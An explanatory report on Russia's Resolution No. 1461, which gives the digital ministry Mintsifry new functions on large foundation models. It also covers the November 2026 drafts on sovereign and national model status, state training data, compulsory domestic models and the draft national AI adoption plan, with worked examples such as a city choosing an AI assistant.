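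The ministry is to analyse how large foundation models are developing. According to ComNews, this includes working out measures to improve the legal regulation of their development, introduction and use. Whoever is responsible for a given rule still decides whether to adopt the ministry's measures.

Suppose the analysis finds that local governments avoid chatbots because it is unclear whether they must archive residents' questions as official correspondence. Mintsifry could propose and draft a clearer rule. If the state archives agency disagreed, the function as ComNews describes it would not allow Mintsifry to overrule the agency.

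The ministry also needs information for its analysis. Russian ministries normally have a general right to request what they need for decisions in their field, so a new function widens what a ministry can reasonably ask about. The digital ministry now has a clearer legal basis for writing to Sber, for example, to ask how much computing power its next model will need. The right probably would not be enough to make a company disclose what it treats as a trade secret, because ComNews mentions no new duty for developers to report.

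The second function is to give methodological support to state bodies and local governments that develop, introduce or use large foundation models. The stated purpose is to make state and municipal administration more efficient. The ministry could, for example, provide a template contract for buying a chatbot or advise officials on which documents they should never paste into one. This function does not cover advice to private companies on their own use of AI.

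State hospitals and schools may also fall outside it on a literal reading, because Russian law classes them as institutions and the wording in ComNews refers to bodies of state power and local self-government. The July draft had referred to public-sector organisations, a broader group. A regional health department, which is a body of state power, could still pass the ministry's guidance on to its hospitals.

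Third, the ministry is to work out incentives for developing, introducing and using the models. This gives it a clear basis for proposing subsidies or tax breaks, but no money to pay for them. The loan and grant scheme that the ministry had proposed in October was separate, and still needed its own funding and rules after the government adopted No. 1461. Kommersant described the scheme right after the coordination plan in its item of 3 November, so readers could easily have taken them for one decision.

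If the scheme also supports narrower AI products, Mintsifry will need another basis for that part, probably its older responsibility for the IT industry and its management of the federal project "Artificial Intelligence".

### Comparison with the July draft

The table compares the July functions the press described with ComNews's account of the resolution. "Kept" means that the account includes the function, at least for large foundation models. "Open" means that ComNews does not mention the function, though the resolution may still include it.

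| Function in the July draft | In ComNews's account of No. 1461 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Act as the federal body for AI policy and legal regulation | Propose improvements to the regulation of large foundation models | Proposals kept, wider role open |
| Sign off other bodies' drafts on AI | Not mentioned | Open; the ministry already received such drafts and could comment |
| Coordinate adoption in public administration and key industries | Not mentioned | Open |
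| Set priority areas and review regional digital programmes | Not mentioned | Open |
| Propose ways to assess the results of AI | Analyse how large foundation models are developing | Possibly kept in another form |
| Write recommendations for public-sector organisations | Give methodological support to state and local bodies | Kept |
| Define support measures for developers | Work out incentives for development, introduction and use | Kept |
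| Support the creation of large foundation models | Covered by the incentives | Kept |
| Regulate access to state data for training | Not mentioned | Open; the ministry already ran the state data platform |
| Promote data centres | Not mentioned | Open; it already set requirements for those of the state cloud |
| Provide AI through GosTech | Not mentioned | Open; it already operated GosTech |
| Help train specialists and review educational standards | Not mentioned | Open |
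| Develop international cooperation on AI | Not mentioned | Open |

No row is marked "narrowed" or "dropped", because a news summary can show that a document includes a function but is poor evidence that the document omits another. For example, the introduction to ComNews's article mentions support for "federal and local" authorities, which would leave out the regions, but the body mentions state bodies and local governments, which includes them. A reader of the introduction alone could have concluded that the government had cut the regions out.

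Some evidence still suggests that ComNews's list is complete. Vyacheslav Degtyarev of K2 NeuroTech, whom the paper interviewed, listed the same tasks: analysis, proposals on regulation, methodological support and incentives. He may have read the resolution himself or relied on a reporter's summary.

Before the government adopted No. 1461, the law firm Firm.One had described Mintsifry's tasks under the AI law, and its list was almost identical to the one in the resolution. The simplest explanation is that No. 1461 took the tasks from the law. Most of the July functions, including the right to sign off other ministries' drafts, were not on Firm.One's list, so a resolution that only followed the law would have left them out.

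### The ministry's explanation

Mintsifry's press service told ComNews that the AI law had come into force during the year and that the government was bringing the Regulation on the ministry into line with it. This explains why the functions on ComNews's list concern large foundation models, which are the subject of the law.

The explanation does not fully account for the departure from the July draft, because the ministry had given much the same reason for that draft's far broader list of functions. When the ministry published the draft on 3 July, its press service had already told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the amendments would bring existing documents into line with legislation. The State Duma had not yet held its first vote on the AI bill.

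When the government aligns a Regulation with a law, it must name a body for the tasks the law creates, but it may also use the same resolution to give that body other functions, provided they do not contradict a higher act. The law would not have prevented the government from asking Mintsifry to help train specialists or develop international cooperation.

Neither statement by the press service explains why particular functions were removed. Other ministries may have objected to the right of approval, or government lawyers may have preferred to include only what the law required. Mintsifry may also have asked for less to get something adopted before the end of the year. The lawyers' preference would best explain why the text matches the law, but objections from other ministries could easily have led to the same text, since copying the law is a natural compromise when ministries cannot agree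 on anything wider.

### Whether the ministry can now coordinate AI

The resolution probably does not give Mintsifry a general power to coordinate AI adoption. ComNews does not mention one, although coordination had been the main news a week earlier and a reporter had good reason to look for it. The AI law also assigns the coordination of federal bodies' work on large foundation models to the government as a whole. If the drafters copied only the ministry's tasks from the law, they would have left coordination with the government.

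The main evidence that the ministry received a coordinating role is the announcement of 3 November. It came from the government's own press service, and the government adopted the text within a week. The announcement is consistent with the adopted text if the press service used "coordination" loosely to mean analysis, guidance and incentives. Most people would say that an official who writes common guidance for twenty agencies is coordinating them. ComNews may also have left out a coordinating clause, so it is likely but not certain that the resolution gives the ministry no such role.

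The difference would matter if, for example, Mintsifry asked the transport ministry to delay its own computer-vision project so that two agencies could share one system. With a general coordinating function, Mintsifry could base the request on a line in the Regulation that covered all AI. With only the functions ComNews lists, the transport ministry could reply that its project involves no large foundation model, and Mintsifry would have to rely on its older powers over state IT or on its management of the federal project.

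Mintsifry could also turn to Dmitry Chernyshenko, the deputy prime minister who had just taken over digital matters, because his responsibility for AI policy extends beyond large foundation models. If he told the two ministries to share a system, Mintsifry would hardly need its own coordinating clause.

His predecessor, Dmitry Grigorenko, had left the government, according to Vesti's *Чернышенко расширил полномочия и будет курировать цифровизацию России* (2026). The choice of the AI subcommittee's next head would matter a good deal to Mintsifry, which received its new functions just as it lost the official who had settled its disputes with other ministries and knew the AI programme best.

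### What companies expected

The three companies ComNews interviewed did not expect the resolution to change much by itself. Degtyarev, who heads product development at K2 NeuroTech, part of the IT integrator K2 Integration, said it creates no new requirements for business and starts no funding programme. But he expected it to eventually affect the whole market, beginning with developers of large foundation models and the companies that install products based on them in the public sector.

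Degtyarev thought the main effect could come from the state being clearer about what it wants to buy. Public bodies often know they are supposed to introduce AI before they know what they want it to do. A supplier asked for "an AI assistant" learns almost nothing about how many people will use it, which documents it must read or how the buyer will judge its answers. If the ministry's guidance helps officials describe the task and measure the result, suppliers can estimate the work before they bid.

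Nikita Vekesser, who leads AI products at the software company Orion Soft, also expected the first effect to be on public purchases. He suggested common criteria for quality, security and running costs, so that agencies and municipalities could more easily compare products and adopt uses that others had already tested. He said practical changes for companies would begin only with specific support measures and clear rules for introducing AI.

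Common criteria would help established suppliers more than newcomers. A company whose assistant had passed the recommended tests in one region could offer the results to the next, while a newcomer would first have to find a customer willing to test its product. The ministry could reduce this advantage by publishing the tests so that any developer could run them before its first sale.

Zaur Abutalimov, the head of the video-surveillance company Ivideon, was more concerned with what developers need. In his view, the wider powers could affect the market if the ministry's measures made development cheaper and adoption simpler. He thought the effect would depend on who gets computing power and data, how officials choose projects, and what happens after the pilot. The last condition matters because a city can test a program with a federal grant and be pleased with it, but have no money in its own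 budget for the full system.

Abutalimov's company, Ivideon, is also an example of how limited the adopted functions may be. Programs that recognise people or vehicles in camera images are usually too specialised to count as large foundation models. Unless Ivideon builds products on a general-purpose model, most of any benefits from ComNews's list would go to other firms.

All three companies would gain from more state spending on technology, so they had some reason to welcome the resolution warmly, which makes their restraint fairly convincing. Degtyarev's statement about requirements also matches what an amendment to a ministry's Regulation can do. The measures the companies were waiting for began to take shape within weeks. On 27 November Vedomosti reported that the ministry and IT specialists had drawn up a package of documents on large foundation models.

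### A city chooses an AI assistant

The administration of a hypothetical Russian city of 300,000 people wants an AI assistant to answer questions about rubbish collection, building permits and kindergarten places. In late November 2026 it has offers from two suppliers. One has built its assistant on Sber's GigaChat. The other has adapted an open Chinese model and would run it on servers in Russia.

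The purchase falls within the ministry's new function of methodological support, because the buyer is a local government body and both assistants use large foundation models. The head of the city's IT department can ask Mintsifry for a model specification, a set of test questions or advice on running costs. The ministry could have answered such a request before, but the Regulation now makes this work one of its tasks, so an official there can more easily justify spending time on it.

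Good guidance could be very valuable to the city. Suppose residents ask 100,000 questions a year. The GigaChat assistant costs 6 million roubles a year and answers 92% of them correctly, while a second assistant costs 3 million and answers 85% correctly. GigaChat would give 8,000 wrong answers and the second assistant 15,000. Choosing GigaChat would therefore cost an extra 3 million roubles and avoid 7,000 mistakes, or about 430 roubles per mistake avoided.

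Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the mistakes are. A wrong collection day for old furniture would mildly irritate a resident, but a wrong deadline for a kindergarten application could mean that a family loses its place and the city spends many hours dealing with the complaint. A useful guide would tell the IT department to count serious mistakes separately.

The comparison also works only if both suppliers' assistants answer the same questions. If each supplier chooses its own, the weaker assistant can easily appear better. A small city administration may have nobody who can design a fair test, but the ministry could design one and let hundreds of municipalities use it. Vekesser and Degtyarev had this kind of benefit in mind, and the ministry could provide it without the power to give anyone orders.

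If the ministry has not published a test, the city has to write its own for now. The new function does not by itself entitle the city to an answer by a certain date. The city also may not want to wait, because Putin wanted the speed of AI adoption to become the most important indicator in the yearly rating of the regions' digital transformation. A governor who cares about the rating may press the mayor to sign a contract before the guidance arrives.

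The resolution provides no new money, so the city still has to pay from its own budget or find a grant. It must also follow the existing laws on public procurement and personal data, including the restrictions on buying foreign software. If a resident types in a passport number, the city has the same duties to protect it as it had in October.

The resolution also does not specify which model the city should choose, and the government has not yet decided where public bodies must use only sovereign or national models. The installation date could matter more than anything in the resolution, because the AI law provides a transition period for models already in use on 1 March 2027. An assistant based on the Chinese model would qualify for it if the city had the assistant running by then and kept the data in Russia, but not if the city installed it in April.

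The city could also wait for a ready-made service, which might save it from running its own comparison. In October Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin told the ministry's "Digital Solutions" forum that federal, regional and municipal institutions would get access to complete Russian AI products through GosTech, CNews reported. The announcement came a month before the government adopted No. 1461, so the plan does not seem to depend on the new functions.

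Once the assistant is running, Mintsifry has no more power over it than before. If the assistant gives a resident the wrong deadline, the resident can complain to the city or go to court under the existing rules. The ministry can study the case and improve its guidance.

If the mayor instead spent the money on a program that counts cars at junctions, the new function of methodological support would not cover it, because a program that can only count cars is not a large foundation model. The city would still face many of the same questions about accuracy and cost, but any help from Mintsifry would have to come under its older responsibility for information technology.

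## The rules and the national plan proposed in late November

On 24 November 2026 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin presented a draft national plan for AI adoption. Three days later Mintsifry announced that it had put a package of subordinate acts on sovereign and national models out for public discussion. The plan covers all kinds of AI, while the acts cover only large foundation models. A hospital's X-ray program could therefore count towards a target in the plan but could not enter the ministry's register of models.

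### What the package contains

The ministry says it wrote the package together with the IT industry. Kommersant links its report to project 173259 on the federal portal. The press describes three subjects, but the package may cover them in more than three documents.

| Subject | Proposed procedure | Who decides | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting sovereign and national status | Laboratory test, application to Mintsifry, agreement of the security agencies | Government commission on digital development | 1 March 2027 |
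| Extra criteria for national models | The developer controls the model's essential characteristics and can freely train it further | Presumably the same commission, when it grants the status | 1 March 2027 |
| Access to state data for training | Developers use ready datasets or request missing ones | Not named in the ministry's announcement | 1 March 2027 |

The ministry said in a statement carried by Prime that the date applies to the "main provisions", so some details could start later. The AI law's articles on the two statuses take effect on the same day.

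### How a developer would obtain a status

Sostav gives the fullest account of the procedure:

1. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences tests the model and writes an expert report.
2. The developer applies to Mintsifry, which checks the documents.
3. Mintsifry sends the application to the security agencies for their agreement.
4. The AI subcommittee puts the model before the government commission on digital development.
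5. The commission grants or refuses the status.
6. Mintsifry enters an approved model in a public register, and the developer gets priority access to state support.

Mintsifry would run the procedure but not make the final decision. Its officials could return an application with missing papers, but they could not register a model the commission had refused. The subcommittee would also have a say on every model, so the choice of Dmitry Grigorenko's successor as its head will matter to developers as well as to Mintsifry.

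The accounts do not name the security agencies, though the FSB and FSTEC are the obvious candidates. Neither Sostav nor Kommersant mentions a deadline for the agencies to agree or a way for the commission to overrule a refusal.

The institute would check whether models comply with Russian law and with what Kommersant calls traditional values and Sostav calls "cultural context". CNews reported in August that the authorities and business had agreed on the values test, and SecurityLab noted that the test would apply only to models seeking one of the two statuses.

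The number of bad answers the institute allows will matter as much as the questions. Suppose it asks 1,000 questions and allows ten bad answers. A model that answers 1% of such questions badly would pass roughly six times in ten, depending only on luck. A developer could reasonably ask for a second attempt or a larger set of questions.

Using a single laboratory should make the results comparable, but it could also create a queue. If ten models had a status and each got a new version every quarter, testing every version in full would mean 40 tests a year. According to CNews, officials were still discussing with the industry in August when a status could be suspended or ended, and the November accounts cover only how a developer gets one. The old problem of how to handle updates to an approved model may therefore remain unsolved.

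ComNews's list of functions under Resolution No. 1461 also does not include receiving applications or keeping a register. A government resolution on the status procedure could give Mintsifry both tasks, because it would have the same rank as No. 1461. If the government adopts the procedure by resolution, the ministry's work on individual models will rest mainly on the November package.

### The August criteria and the November ones

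In August CNews, citing Kommersant, reported stricter conditions for national models. The developer had to be a Russian legal entity and own exclusive rights to a list of components:

- the training parameters of the architecture, including configuration files
- the network's topology, meaning how its layers connect
- the source code for training and running the model
- the "configuration of the context window", which concerns how much text the model can take in at once

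CNews concluded that far from every AI company would qualify.

The November announcement uses a different test. The developer must independently control the model's essential characteristics and be able to train it further without restriction, even if this changes what the model does. The ministry's statement describes further training as a freedom, although Kommersant's wording could suggest that it is an obligation. The ministry's version makes more sense, since nobody would benefit from forcing developers to retrain a model that works.

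A company can alter an open-source model as much as it likes, but it does not hold exclusive rights to the model, because thousands of others can do the same. If the November test has replaced the August one, the ministry has made national status much easier to reach for anyone who starts from a foreign model. But the press summaries are short, and the drafts may still require exclusive rights, for example in a definition of "control".

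### T-Pro as a test case

This matters for models such as T-Pro 2.0, which T-Bank's technology company released in 2025. The company built the 32-billion-parameter model by further training Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

T-Pro is large and general enough to count as a large foundation model, but it cannot be sovereign because its Russian developer could not repeat Alibaba's original training.

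To get national status, T-Bank would first have to meet the AI law's ordinary conditions. Its parent is listed on the Moscow stock exchange, so T-Bank would need to trace the parent's shareholders to show that it satisfies the ownership rule. It would also have to follow the rule on data centres.

The Russian developers seem able to meet the November criteria. Alibaba published Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model and use it commercially. The developers have already trained it further and adapted how it splits Cyrillic text, which is fairly good evidence that they can change how it works.

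T-Pro would probably fail the August criteria. Its developers can own the code they wrote, but they cannot have exclusive rights to a network design that Alibaba has released for anyone to use.

The description of national models as "trained in Russia" in the ministry's statement could still cause trouble, because Alibaba did the first and most expensive part of Qwen3's training elsewhere. The phrase must refer to the Russian company's own training, since otherwise the permission to build on foreign open models would be almost useless. The final text should make this explicit.

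Getting approval from the security agencies may be the harder stage. SecurityLab reported on 26 November that digital minister Maksut Shadaev had drawn a distinction between open models and open-source software. Programmers can read and rework the source code of an open program, but part of an open model, or of the information about it, remains closed. For example, Alibaba has not published all the data it used to train Qwen3. An inspector could test how T-Pro behaves but could not trace all of its behaviour to its source, and an agency that wanted to refuse approval could cite that gap.

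### Access to state data

Developers of sovereign and national models could use the datasets that state bodies have already prepared. They could also report a need for data missing from the catalogues. The drafts exclude personal information and secrets protected by law.

A developer who wants a model to explain welfare benefits could, for instance, use an existing dataset of official rules and guidance. Real questions from citizens would be more useful for training, since people rarely use the wording of regulations. If no dataset of such questions existed, the developer could ask for one, but someone in the agency would have to remove names, addresses and anything else that identified the writers.

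That work costs money, and the agency gets little in return. A right to submit a request is much less useful if the agency can decline, and the published accounts do not specify who would settle a dispute. The June version of the AI bill required the FSB's agreement for access to state data, so the FSB could have a say over both the model and its training data.

None of the accounts mentions a preliminary status for models still in training. Without one, state data would mainly help companies improve models that already have a status, and newcomers would have to build their first version from other data.

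### Where domestic models would be compulsory

The reported package does not list where organisations may use only domestic models. On 6 October, Mishustin said the government itself would define these cases in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure. Prime wrote that these areas would be reserved for sovereign models. *Кабмин определит случаи для использования только суверенных моделей ИИ* (2026), an article in parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, also included national models, as the AI law does.

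This difference is large for Yandex or T-Bank, and officials had not settled the matter by late November. At the strategy session with Mishustin on 24 November, some participants wanted to allow only sovereign models, while others wanted organisations to be free to install open models and train them further. SecurityLab reports that participants identified four fields for tighter rules: education, health care, public administration and critical information infrastructure.

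Mintsifry's position lies between the two camps. It wants to make sovereign and national models compulsory in the four fields, with some exceptions. An organisation that uses a sovereign model could run an open foreign one alongside it.

Shadaev argues for using both models in parallel on the same tasks so that everyone can see where the open one does better and Russian developers have a reason to improve. A hospital, for example, might have GigaChat and an open Chinese model each draft a discharge letter from the same notes, and doctors would compare the two. But the hospital would need servers for both models, and it is unclear whether a doctor could send the patient the Chinese model's letter if it was better. If not, the hospital would be paying for a comparison that mainly benefited the Russian developer.

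Shadaev says large companies object much as they did to rules on Russian software, arguing that open models are free and sometimes more capable than domestic ones. He replies that Russian developers cannot invest in better models without customers. Both points are true, and compulsory use would settle the dispute by making hospitals, schools and power companies pay part of the cost of developing Russian models.

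It is hard to say how much quality would be lost. Shadaev estimated on 12 November that Russian language models were 6 to 12 months behind the leaders, CNews reported. Free open models also tend to trail the leaders, so an organisation that had to give one up might lose less than that. On some tasks, such as answering questions about Russian law, it might lose nothing.

At the same conference, Shadaev promised not to restrict AI-written products in the register of Russian software, including those written with foreign models. The rules proposed in late November instead cover the model that runs inside a product after a customer installs it. A Russian company could therefore use a foreign model to write a hospital records program and register the program as Russian, but the program might need a Russian model to summarise the records.

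Shadaev warned developers to think about how safe their products are when foreign models write most of the code. He said the ministry was considering ways to encourage companies to use domestic models for coding, so for now it prefers incentives to a ban.

The law firm Firm.One had worried about dominant developers of domestic models. Shadaev expects the register to include at least two sovereign models and several national ones in spring 2027, and says the ministry wants more models and continued competition. Two suppliers are better than one, but a buyer restricted to two still has limited bargaining power. Admitting national models would help such buyers more than anything else in the current proposals.

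His forecast also suggests that the ministry reads the law loosely. He described a sovereign model as one made entirely with domestic technology and no borrowed components. By the companies' own account, no Russian system met that standard in the spring. For at least two models to qualify within months, the ministry must be prepared to overlook some foreign components.

The ministry says the new rules will make AI services safer for citizens and businesses. The reported checks support part of that claim, since they may catch a model that breaks Russian law and they keep data in the country. But none of the reported checks covers whether a model gives correct medical or legal answers, so a model could pass every stage and still recommend the wrong dose of a drug.

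Supporters of domestic models can also argue that Russia needs independence. Vladimir Putin said that Russia must not depend on an external "off switch", according to a headline on Life.ru. This is a strong reason to avoid a service that runs on an American company's servers, but a weaker one to avoid an open model on a server in Moscow. The foreign developer can only stop publishing new versions of an open model, not switch off copies already downloaded.

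### The draft national plan

Putin requested the national plan at the AI Journey conference in November 2025 and followed up with written instructions in January. Mishustin announced at a strategy session on the adoption and regulation of AI that the draft was ready, as RIA Novosti reported in *В России подготовили проект национального плана внедрения ИИ в экономику* (2026). He said the plan should improve goods and services, save time and lower financial and administrative costs.

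Officials had been drawing up and revising the list of targets all year. In June it had nearly 200 targets for 2026 alone, in 13 sectors and overseen by 20 federal bodies. By 16 July officials had indicators for 19 industries, from finance to tourism and farming, and more than 350 agencies and organisations were taking part in the discussion, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. On 30 September the newspaper reported that the version reviewed by the AI subcommittee contained more than 170 indicators in 16 industries for 2027–2030, with 32 federal bodies responsible for meeting them.

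The newspaper does not explain why three industries disappeared over the summer, though officials may have merged some of them. The number of responsible bodies matters more for whoever coordinates the plan. Each body had about ten targets on average in June and about five by September. More agencies now have a small stake in AI, and for many of them it will be a minor task that is easy to put off.

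Each indicator has a field of use, a target value and somebody responsible for it. Grigorenko said this would let the government judge the real effect of AI instead of counting products. In July he had named higher profits, higher revenue and lower costs as the effects to look for.

This is a sensible change, but such effects are much harder to measure. An official can count the clinics that have installed a program, but to show that it saved money, the official must know what those clinics would have spent without it. If costs fell by 5% in clinics with the program and by 4% in similar clinics without it, the program accounts for about one percentage point of the fall, though an agency that wants to look successful will be tempted to attribute the full 5% to the program.

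The government already has a system for checking such reports, at least for the 2026 targets. According to IIS (2026), agencies enter their results for each milestone, and the government's Analytical Center verifies them together with the Center for Expertise and Coordination of Informatization. The second centre is subordinate to Mintsifry, so if this arrangement continues, the ministry will help check the figures, including any for its own targets.

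The September version also had a section on support for developers and for companies that introduce AI, and another on administrative barriers. The section on barriers listed specific rules and procedures that slow companies down, including rules on data access and infrastructure. The subcommittee's working groups drew it up with agencies and the AI industry.

Much of what Mishustin described on 24 November lies outside Mintsifry's usual field. According to Govorit Moskva, he said delivery robots had completed more than two million orders in Russian cities and driverless lorries had covered more than 20 million kilometres over four years. The transport ministry is responsible for lorries, and the functions ComNews listed for No. 1461 would give Mintsifry little authority over them.

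Education is another example. The government's press service reported that universities produced 8,500 graduates in AI specialities in 2025, 20% more than planned, and that more than 1,000 schools offered an extracurricular course on AI. Twenty-two universities were teaching almost 9,500 students in a project for top specialists. The science and education ministries set the standards for such courses, but Mintsifry has an interest in the result because developers and agencies need the graduates.

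### Tests of AI agents

The draft plan has a separate part on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own by searching for data and using programs and digital platforms. Mintsifry is already testing such Russian services, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Кабмин подготовил проект плана по внедрению искусственного интеллекта* (2026). They are meant to help officials analyse legal acts, documents and data. The government plans to extend their use, first within public administration and then to other industries.

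Suppose parliament repeals a law on warehouse safety. An official could ask an agent to find every order that cites it, pick out the provisions that no longer make sense and prepare a table of changes. The agent could work through the whole collection, whereas a chatbot could help with one document at a time. If the agent found 98% of 400 relevant orders, eight would remain in force with references to the repealed law. The official would therefore need a way to check for omissions, such as having a colleague search a sample by hand.

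Reading and analysing are fairly safe first uses, because a person still decides what to do with the result. The risks would grow if an agent could also send letters, change records or approve payments. The newspaper does not name the services or agencies in the tests or give any results, so it is too early to say how well the services work.

The tests fit the ministry's new functions quite well. If the agents run on large foundation models, Mintsifry can turn what it learns into guidance for other state bodies. The rules on compulsory models would probably also apply to the agents, since public administration is one of the four fields.

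### Who would do what

| Task | Mintsifry | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Model status | Checks applications and keeps the register | The institute tests, the security agencies agree, the subcommittee submits and the commission decides |
| State data for training | Drafted the rules | Agencies hold the data |
| Compulsory domestic models | Proposes fields and exceptions | The government decides, with the Bank of Russia's agreement for finance |
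| Targets in the national plan | Presumably answers for those in its own field, and its expert centre may help to check results | The subcommittee reviewed the indicators, and 32 bodies must meet them |
| AI agents in public administration | Tests Russian services | Agencies would use them |
| Barriers in particular industries | Can propose and draft changes | The ministry that wrote the rule normally amends it |

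Mintsifry's role is largest on matters involving large foundation models. In the plan, it is one of many participants, unless the final text gives it a wider coordinating role.

### The timetable

On 8 October Grigorenko told Vesti that he expected the government to adopt the plan within a month. He said it had to do so before the end of the year because officials were already drawing up budgets for it. He also said that many of the measures had in practice begun, so a late signature would not stop all the work. The plan was still a draft on 24 November, and Grigorenko's departure may have contributed to the delay.

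At this year's AI Journey, on 26 November, Putin proposed updating the national AI strategy to cover the period up to 2036, Life.ru reported. The national plan's targets end in 2030, so officials may have to revise or extend them soon after the government adopts them.

There is less time to adopt the rules on models. In the spring Mintsifry allowed four weeks for comments on its AI bill. A consultation of the same length would end around 25 December, just before the long New Year holiday, so adoption in early December is unlikely. The ministry's July draft reached a government session four months after publication. At that speed the new acts would reach the government at the end of March, about four weeks after they are supposed to take effect.
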